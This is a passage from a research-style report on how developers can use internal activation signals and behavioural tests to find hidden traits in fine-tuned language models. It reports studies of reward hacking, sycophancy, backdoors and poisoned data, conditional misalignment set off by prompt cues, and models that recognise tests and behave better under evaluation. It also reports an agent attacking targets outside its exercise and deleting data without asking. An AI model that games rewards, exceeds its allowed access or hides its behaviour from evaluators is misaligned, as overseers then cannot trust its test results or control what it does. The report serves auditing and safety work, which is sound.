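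The agreement depends on using the most strongly gendered names. When Cyberey and colleagues included every name whose bearers are more than 90% one sex, Llama's gap shrank from 4.26 to 1.26 points. Steering seems to have measured how the model responds to a very strong gender cue, which many real applications won't contain.

The names test also covered only credit scoring. In a mock trial, steering along a race direction raised the conviction rate of a legal model, Saul-7B, by almost 20 points, compared with about 3 points from varying the defendant's dialect. But steering along a race direction built from another dataset raised it by less than 5 points, and stating the defendant's race in the prompt produced a gap of almost 15 points the other way. No further behavioral test settled which figure was right. In college admissions and medical diagnosis, both steering and ordinary tests mostly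 showed little bias, so steering doesn't find a problem everywhere.

Unlike a projection shift, this audit changes activations and then measures the model's output. The retailer could do something similar by building a direction for angry customers and steering the assistant along it at different strengths while it handles the same refund request. If approvals rose with steering strength, the team would have found a weakness without writing every kind of angry message.

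### Probes for reward hacking

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that monitor a model while it works. Goodfire first found a direction associated with reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple, artificial code examples. The direction also responds to ordinary web text about gaming a measure, such as a passage on computer makers who tune their machines for speed tests, so it is less likely to reflect only a quirk of the code examples.

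Goodfire tested three openly available models on three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Its definition was broad and included reasoning about hidden tests and copying memorized solutions. Its probes caught hacks that language models missed when reading the monitored model's written reasoning, and the probes generalized well beyond their training data.

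A developer who wants to use a probe to block releases needs to know both how many hacks it catches and how often it flags honest work. Runs like Goodfire's contain few honest examples for measuring the second rate. Where 96% of runs involve hacking, a probe that flagged every run would be right 96% of the time, but it couldn't distinguish honest runs from hacks.

These probes also detect cheating while it happens, which is easier than predicting it from a model's activations on neutral prompts. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) comes closer to prediction. Qu built a monitor using an early version of a coding model and no model-generated examples of hacking. Further training then made the model hack more, and the unchanged monitor detected the hacking in the later version. A developer can therefore build a monitor before a problem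 becomes serious, although Qu's monitor could detect hacking only once it began.

### When a signal without bad answers should count

If an internal signal predicts bad answers in situations the tests left out, that weakens the objection that a shift harms nobody unless a bad answer follows. The reward-hacking model and the loan decisions both support this reply.

Both examples are small, and in the first the researchers knew which model had learned to cheat when they chose the further tests. For better evidence, researchers could take a large set of fine-tuned models that had all passed the ordinary tests, fix the signal and its threshold in advance, and test every model in many new situations, using judges who didn't know the readings. If 12 of 20 models above the threshold misbehaved and only 2 of 20 below it did, the signal would have predicted misbehavior that the ordinary tests missed,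 whereas counts of 3 and 2 would mean it had added almost nothing.

The set would have to include models trained on harmless data, because ordinary fine-tuning changes activations too. It would also have to keep the ordinary test separate from the wider ones. Nghiem and colleagues, for example, use trait directions to detect emergent misalignment at intermediate stages of training, and they treat the results of a behavioral test as the truth. This is a sensible way to check whether activations can replace the test, but it can't show whether they reveal something the test misses, because it would count a correct early warning as a false alarm.

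Evidence about one trait may not carry over to another, so the retailer would need results for sycophancy. It could run a small version of the study by fine-tuning several assistants on sets of chats that differ in the share of agents who gave way to customers. It could then check whether, among the assistants that passed its ordinary tests, those with larger projection shifts were the ones that approved the hot wash when a customer threatened a bad review.

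## The case for using internal signals to direct behavioral tests

The retailer could also treat a projection shift as a reason to run a targeted behavioral test, and base the release decision on the result. If the assistant's activations had moved toward sycophancy, the team would write a few hundred conversations in which customers insist on false claims, get angry or threaten bad reviews. It would release the assistant only if it stood firm in these conversations.

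Under this policy, the owner of a blocked model would still see a bad answer, and a false alarm would usually lead to some extra testing rather than a blocked launch. The policy also helps with rare triggers, such as the review threats, which a random sample of messages would probably miss. Suppose the activations pointed to such threats, and the assistant gave way to half of them. A test of ten threatening messages would then miss the problem only about once in a thousand tries (0.5^10 ≈ 0.001).

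Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe much of this as a possible workflow for audits. An investigator uses their activation-to-text tool to form hypotheses, then validates them with other methods that may take more resources, such as searching the training data, taking further internal measurements, and testing behavior. Letting the behavioral test result decide whether to release a model goes beyond their workflow. It is a two-stage rule in which the internal signal only determines which models get the extra test.

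A projection shift is of limited help in writing that test because it doesn't show which situations bring out the trait. Several newer tools turn activations into words, which can suggest questions to ask the model.

### The Activation Difference Lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues introduced a method that needs the original and fine-tuned models but not the training data. They found that fine-tuning on one narrow subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text.

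The researchers ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens. For each position they calculated

average change = mean of (fine-tuned activation − original activation) over all samples

The five resulting vectors represent what fine-tuning added regardless of the text. The researchers translated them into words with two existing techniques. The logit lens runs each vector through the model's final step, which normally turns activations into probabilities for the next token. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt whose pattern is to repeat each word, so the model tends to output the words that the vector most resembles. Patchscope worked better, with 20% to 80% of its top 20 tokens at the most informative position relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of model. For a model trained on risky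 financial advice, the relevant tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

Next, the researchers steered the fine-tuned model with the average change while it answered 20 ordinary requests. They used the greatest strength that kept the text coherent, because strong steering exaggerates whatever the model has learned. When they asked the finance model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

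Finally, an AI agent running on GPT-5 received the tokens and one steered and one unsteered answer to each request. It was told to form hypotheses about the fine-tuning, test them by questioning both models, and then reconsider. Another model graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required identifying the broad subject of the training, and higher grades required specifics.

The 33 test models came from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had trained on bad advice that causes emergent misalignment. Another six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

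| Agent's evidence | Questions allowed | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent got most of its advantage from the activations and a little more from asking five questions. This is good evidence that internal signals can lead to the right hypothesis, but the hypothesis was about what the model had been trained on. The retailer already knows that it trained the model on support chats and wants to learn whether the chats did any harm. Without asking any questions, an agent reliably noticed misaligned data or odd behavior in only three of the six models trained on bad advice.

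The comparison also somewhat favors activations. The chat-only agents saw ordinary answers to the same 20 requests, but they lacked the scaffolded text tools that Sheshadri and colleagues used to get their best results. A text-only investigator with better tools might have narrowed the gap.

### Why the trace can disappear

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake baking, a model can make better predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned model's activations along the average direction to the original model's value. Its predictions got worse on the training documents but improved on ordinary text in two of three models, as expected if the constant signal hurts predictions elsewhere. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on ordinary text, though by no more than when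 the researchers replaced its activations along unrelated directions.

If overfitting is the cause, more varied data should weaken the trace. The researchers mixed different amounts of ordinary web text into 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding only 4,000 web texts weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with twice as much web text as training documents, steered answers looked almost like ordinary ones. Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace with the smallest addition, but it also learned the false facts less well. The other two models kept more of what they had learned.

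Broad training, such as the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. The retailer's 20,000 chats all come from one support desk, so they would probably leave a clear trace, but much of it might reflect topics such as returns and delivery times. If the team mixed in general conversations to preserve the assistant's other skills, the trace could fade while some of the sycophancy remained.

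Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects what the tools can find. They used seven methods to teach small models, with about a billion parameters, three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in what the tools found would then reflect the method more than the strength of the behavior.

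The researchers applied four internal tools, including steering with activation differences and activation oracles. In most cases, the easiest model to read was substantially easier than the hardest, even though both had the same quirk. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had added them during the model's original preference training, alongside much unrelated data. They were generally far harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's transcripts (distillation).

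These results concern small models and unusual behaviors, but they count against skipping tests because an internal signal is weak or absent. The retailer should run its ordinary sycophancy test regardless of the activations and use internal signals only to add further tests.

### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, produces sentences instead of a list of tokens. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which one activation replaces a word, and it writes a short description of that activation. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer is rewarded for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and the reconstructor is trained to make its reconstructions more accurate.

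The researchers measure success by the share of variation that the reconstruction captures:

share captured = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. If guessing the mean gave an average squared error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gave 0.3, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

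This objective does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore begin by training both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and they penalize the verbalizer for straying too far from its starting point. The descriptions stay readable, but they often include made-up details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

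The descriptions are more often right about broad themes than about details, and claims that recur at several tokens are more often right than claims that appear once. The researchers found both patterns by checking descriptions against the input text. They can't check claims about what the model is "thinking" this way, so they looked for independent evidence in each case study.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

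Anthropic used these autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one conversation, the word "vodka" might have prompted the Russian reply, but the autoencoders' descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such conversations, the descriptions named the reply's language well before the reply began and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

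The model seemed fixed on the user's supposed native language, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated the training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found training data that matched this description, which is strong corroboration because the data exist independently of anything the verbalizer wrote. However, the researchers first noticed the problem through the model's strange replies, and the activations then helped to explain them.

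In another case where behavior came first, an automated audit found that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one example, the researchers rigged a calculator-like tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deception. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

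To check this account, they used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an answer. The graphs confirmed that the model had computed 491 in advance and that this result outweighed the tool's. This evidence supports that mechanism better than it supports the claim that the model did not intend to deceive, which still depends on how one reads the descriptions.

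Steering is a more direct check. In a toy experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the answer, although the original behavior depended heavily on small details of the prompt.

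### Checking whether a model recognizes the test

A targeted test can fail if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves better than usual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this by describing the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and having a grader search the descriptions for references to a test. They flagged a transcript if any of its descriptions contained such a reference. Two researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader agreed with them 97% of the time.

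The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, the share of transcripts flagged fell or stayed the same in every one, though some differences were small enough to be noise.

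The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. In an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the 50 randomly chosen tokens often didn't include any from the relevant passage. The retailer could use the method to compare two drafts of a test. If the descriptions often mentioned evaluations when a customer asked about the wool coat, the team could rewrite the messages to include the kinds of typos and order details found in real ones.

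### From descriptions to new tests

In the Opus 4.6 cases, the descriptions mostly explain behavior that auditors had already seen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help an investigator who starts with less information. They gave an AI agent a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One of its habits was to put chocolate in recipes, which reward models supposedly scored higher.

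Agents with an autoencoder could identify this motive without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, examined the model's activations during the answer, and found descriptions that linked the habit to known biases of reward models. However, the autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. It was more useful for connecting a habit to its cause, which can still suggest new tests. For example, an investigator who learns why the model adds chocolate can ask it about other things reward models supposedly like.

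The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's individual biases but not the general idea of exploiting reward models. Finding no worrying descriptions at one layer is therefore only weak reassurance.

Training an autoencoder takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, it took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, after the initial training on summaries. Each description also takes about 500 tokens to write, so examining every token of a long conversation is impractical. The retailer could skip this training if its assistant is based on one of the open models for which the researchers have released autoencoders. They report that an autoencoder usually transfers well to other fine-tuned versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully.

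### Comparing individual neurons

A less resource-intensive approach uses the model's own neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. A neuron here is a unit inside a layer that adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. An investigator can interpret it by looking at the passages that activate it and the words its vector promotes, without labeled examples or a sparse autoencoder.

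Researchers had largely stopped analyzing single neurons because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In a companion post, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it contributes the word "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

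Shone and Dunlap applied the comparison to models with emergent misalignment, models that had learned preferences from unrelated data, and models with backdoors (hidden behaviors set off by a particular cue). They found neurons behind the trained behaviors, and these neurons helped an auditor discover what the models had learned from fine-tuning. Backdoors are an especially useful case because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model may be unable to describe its own trigger. An autoencoder built from copies of the model might then miss the trigger, but comparing neurons could still find it.

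If a neuron that promotes words of apology became more active after fine-tuning, the retailer would have reason to test the model on messages from angry customers. The change would not establish sycophancy, since a good support assistant also apologizes when a parcel arrives late. In the same work, neurons were usually worse at recognizing harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

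### Anthropic's position in December 2026

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand a model's mechanisms completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's answers and written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

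Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Anthropic also uses internal evidence to investigate incidents in which its models misbehaved. Monitoring a deployed model differs from deciding whether to release one, but a developer that won't rely mainly on these tools after release has little reason to let one of them block a release on its own.

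### A strong signal that survives every test

The policy is hard to apply when internal signals and behavioral tests disagree. Suppose the support assistant has a large projection shift and the descriptions of its activations repeatedly mention the need to placate customers, yet it passes every targeted test. If the team relies on the test results, it must release the assistant despite a warning it can't explain. If the team keeps testing until something fails, it is treating the internal signal as a veto, which the policy was meant to avoid.

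Endless testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of flagging a sound assistant, and the team runs 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one flags it is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

The team should therefore decide how many conversations to run, and how many failures would block the release, before it starts testing. Suppose it runs 300 varied conversations with review threats and the assistant handles all of them well. If the true failure rate were 1%, a perfect result would occur only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably below 1%. At five such threats a day, a 1% rate would mean one bad answer every 20 days on average. This estimate covers only the situation the team thought to test.

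Before accepting the result, the team can check some explanations for the conflict. The assistant may have recognized the tests, in which case more realistic prompts might change its answers. The signal may also reflect the subject of the chats rather than their manner. The team could test this by steering the assistant with the average change in its activations from fine-tuning, as the Activation Difference Lens does, while customers make false claims. The suspicion would remain if the assistant then approved hot washes, but if it only talked about parcels, that would suggest the signal reflects the subject. Steering along the sycophancy direction would be less informative, because that direction can make a sound model sycophantic too.

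The model may still have a trigger that nobody has guessed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) offers a way to look for one without searching through prompts. An auditor fine-tunes the suspect model a little further on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers while limiting which parameters can change. In controlled settings, this brought out hidden behaviors even when the auditor did not know the trigger and the added data did not closely match the behavior. Nobody has yet established how the method compares with other auditing methods, so a clean result would be only limited evidence that the model has no hidden behavior.

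If these checks also find nothing, the retailer should probably release the assistant. A ruined coat is cheap to replace, and the team can start with a small share of customers, have staff review refunds, and withdraw the assistant if it starts to give in. The unexplained signal would be a reason to watch it more closely. But if a model helps to triage patients, a single bad answer could kill someone before any monitor caught it. The developer would have good reason to delay release until it could explain the signal, even if the model passed every test.

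## How often clean behavioral scores hide a trait

A support assistant that passes every behavioral test may be sound, or it may be sycophantic in a way the tests missed. The team may have sampled too few answers to catch a rare failure, and only in that case do more samples help. If the prompts lacked the cue that brings the failure out, the team needs different prompts. If the assistant recognized the tests and behaved better than it would with customers, the team needs prompts that the assistant can't tell from real messages.

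### What 800 clean answers rule out

Suppose the team draws 800 customer messages at random, samples one answer to each and finds nothing wrong. If the assistant gives bad answers at a rate p, the probability of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

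p ≈ 3 / n

When a test of 800 samples finds no bad answers, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of bad answers at 3/800, or 0.375%. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out about 37 bad answers among the retailer's 10,000 daily messages.

Serious misbehavior can be much rarer than that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the company's new model redid the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks in a simulated environment. A monitoring model flagged 34 of them (0.063%) for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. A random sample of 800 of these tasks would have contained no flagged ones about 60% of the time.

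The rule also assumes that the samples are independent. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions. A tester learns less from those 800 answers than from one answer to each of 800 different questions. If the support assistant gives way only in disputes about worn clothes, and these make up one complaint in 20, the probability that eight randomly chosen complaints include no such dispute is 0.95^8 ≈ 0.66. In that case, sampling more answers to the same eight complaints wouldn't reveal the behavior. A random set of 800 different complaints would almost certainly include some of these disputes.

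A standard formula expresses the loss. If the team samples m answers per question, and answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 800 answers, 100 to each of eight questions, and a correlation of only 0.1 between answers to the same question, the effective sample size is 800 / 10.9 ≈ 73, and the upper bound rises from 0.375% to about 4%. If all answers to the same question agreed, the effective size would be eight. The approximation 3/n is too crude for so few samples, but the original equation gives a bound of 31%. Repeated answers are still useful for measuring how often the model answers a particular question badly, but a team that only wants to know whether the model ever gives a bad answer usually learns more from a new question.

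### Prompts that lack the cue

The upper bound holds only for the kind of message that the team sampled. In an example from the GPT-6 Astra system card, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only two of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out its use more explicitly. A tester who used only the more explicit wording would have missed the higher rate.

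Dubiński and colleagues showed in April 2026 that fine-tuning can create a much less obvious dependence on the prompt. They examined three interventions against emergent misalignment: mixing good data into the bad training data, training the model on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad answers look like what the user wanted.

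All three reduced misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, which include how to make a quick buck and what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers then asked the same questions with cues from the training data.

The main experiment mixed bad data, the insecure code from the 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, with good data, helpful replies to ordinary chat messages. The researchers fine-tuned at least three copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture. The cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. These instructions are harmless, and GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers when it received them.

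| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
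| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.3% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Without a cue, the rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. The coding prompt, however, produced some misaligned answers when only 5% of the data was insecure. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

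Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad training examples by becoming worse in general or only in contexts that resemble those examples. Training on good chat data discourages the general change, since a model that was bad everywhere would fit the chats poorly, but it does little to prevent worse behavior on code.

People rarely put everyday questions in a coding template, so such a model might seldom do harm in ordinary use. The researchers' experiment with fish recipes used more natural cues. In the training data, every recipe for fish or seafood contained something dangerous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other recipe was safe. The dangerous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. The researchers then asked each standard question in its usual form and in a version about fish or the sea.

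After fine-tuning on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of requests for ways to make a quick buck in the maritime industry and to 8.7% of messages from someone bored on a fishing trip. It gave none to the usual versions of these questions, and it did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to the usual questions at any mixture, but its appendix shows GPT-4.1 giving some even with 10% poisonous recipes, so ordinary tests would sometimes catch this kind of problem.

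Training on good data after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 chat examples, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, ten times the rate without it. Across three copies with 800 answers each, that is roughly ten misaligned answers against one. In the copy described in detail, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. This alone is weak evidence, although GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern.

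Inoculation prompting led to the least predictable cues. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and could then bring out misaligned answers with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The second prompt did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code.

In another experiment, the data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, they nearly always did. Some also did so when the system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters, which few testers would think to try. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different inoculation prompt, only close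 paraphrases of that prompt brought the persona back.

The effect was weaker when a model was trained on answers it had written itself. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions, either from its own false answers or from another model's. Under the original inoculation prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but did not eliminate it.

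The retailer is better placed than most testers because it has the training data and knows where the assistant will work. If the team had mixed general conversations into the support chats, the assistant might correct every false claim in a plain question about wool coats but accept the same claims when the question came with an order number and the support desk's usual greeting. The team should therefore test the assistant with the system prompt and message format that customers will encounter. A developer whose data came from many sources would have many more possible cues to test.

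### Whether the early warning at 5% was right

The toxic persona latent's activation rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0. Those models may have been conditionally misaligned in a way that the 44 test prompts failed to bring out. If so, the clean score was misleading, and the rise in activation correctly indicated a trait that the score missed. This explanation is more plausible because Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from models trained on 5% insecure code.

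However, the two experiments used different mixtures. Wang and colleagues combined correct and incorrect answers from the same field, so a health question did not necessarily indicate whether its training answer would be good or bad. Dubiński and colleagues paired the bad answers with code or fish and the good ones with something else, which gave the model a cue to learn. A model trained on 5% bad health advice could still have become worse specifically on health questions. It could also have acquired a slight general tendency, too weak to affect any sampled answer.

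Neither study recorded the latent and tested the training cues in the same models. Researchers could settle the question by training models on both kinds of mixture, measuring the latent on neutral prompts, and judging the models' answers with and without cues. If the latent's rise predicted which models failed under cues, that would be good evidence for using it to trigger further tests.

### Models that recognize a test

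A model that has the trait and receives the right cue may also behave well because it has recognized the test. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated Anthropic assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but it took the result as an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

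A model's saying that it suspects a test doesn't prove that the suspicion changed its behavior, so researchers have tried to remove the suspicion. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recalls that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it realized it was being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from November 2025, reports that when Anthropic suppressed features related to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is fairly direct evidence that the clean scores depended on something like test recognition, but it isn't conclusive, because a feature for suspicious content could also make a model careful with real users.

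A model that never mentions a test may still have recognized it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results for two Claude models. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A developer who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the models were getting worse at recognizing tests.

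Apollo Research, an independent tester, found that in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra stated that it suspected a test. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 27.7%. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of test recognition 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated suspicion can't explain the whole improvement, though unstated recognition might.

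Models that recognize a test don't always score better on it. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if real consequences seem absent, which would make them behave worse in tests than in deployment. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Amelie Knecht and colleagues, who edited open models' reasoning to add or remove stated suspicions of being tested and found at most small effects on the answers.

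### Test recognition after fine-tuning

Most of this evidence concerns large general models. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) followed two Olmo 3 models through successive stages of training. At each stage they judged 3,000 answers to prompts from an honesty test. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a raw model to act as an assistant, raised the share of answers with any sign of test awareness from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger one. Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous. The difference between test prompts and ordinary ones also became clearer in the activations.

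This kind of fine-tuning is much broader than training on 20,000 support chats. Heidari and colleagues also did not examine whether awareness made the models answer more honestly. On individual prompts, the internal reading barely predicted whether a model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19 in every model. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, likewise found that probes generally detected test contexts better than the models did when asked, but did not test whether the models' behavior changed.

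In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects) to Python code more often in tests than in ordinary use. They resampled the models' written reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still showed a difference of 7.0% between test and ordinary conditions, and a smaller one showed a difference of 65.3%. Fine-tuning can therefore produce a model that treats tests differently without detectably mentioning them in its reasoning.

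Donnelly and colleagues used a similar approach to check whether activations can reveal that a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about fictional models that add a section sign (§) to their answers when they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most mentions of tests from the model's reasoning, but the model continued to add the sign. It did so in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of answers to real users' messages. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was not a test, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark for which they reported it.

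They then used three kinds of internal tools, built without knowledge of the sign's meaning, to predict when it would appear. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen answer with the sign gets a higher reading than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The best median results across four benchmarks were 0.66 for probes, 0.72 for a method that translates activations into words, and 0.63 for activation oracles. The retailer couldn't rely on readings this weak to confirm that its assistant had taken a test for a real conversation. The result may not extend to every kind of recognition, because this model used the sign mostly with exam-like formats and in only 5% of answers to harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark.

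None of these studies showed test recognition hiding a bad trait in a model that a business had fine-tuned for ordinary work. The evidence on smaller open models is also somewhat reassuring. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no stated awareness of being tested in most of the open models it surveyed, and found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was. The support assistant was also trained on real conversations, which gave it no obvious reason to learn to tell customers from testers, though it may retain any ability to recognize tests that its original model had.

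If the assistant passes an artificial test but fails with customers, it may have recognized the test, or the test may have lacked a cue that triggers the failure. The team can find out which by changing one thing at a time. It could take messages in the support desk's format and run them with and without a line in the system prompt saying that the conversation is a test. If the assistant gives way only without the line, it is reacting to the test. If it gives way in both cases but stops when the team removes the order number and greeting, the format is the cue.

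### Frequency outside constructed experiments

Nobody knows how often an ordinary fine-tuned model with clean scores has a hidden trait. Dubiński and colleagues chose training data that they expected to cause misalignment, and Donnelly and colleagues trained their model to use the sign. A figure such as 22.3% measures how often an affected model misbehaves under a cue, not how many commercial models are affected. To estimate that, researchers would have to randomly sample fine-tuned models that had passed their tests and closely examine how they behaved with real users.

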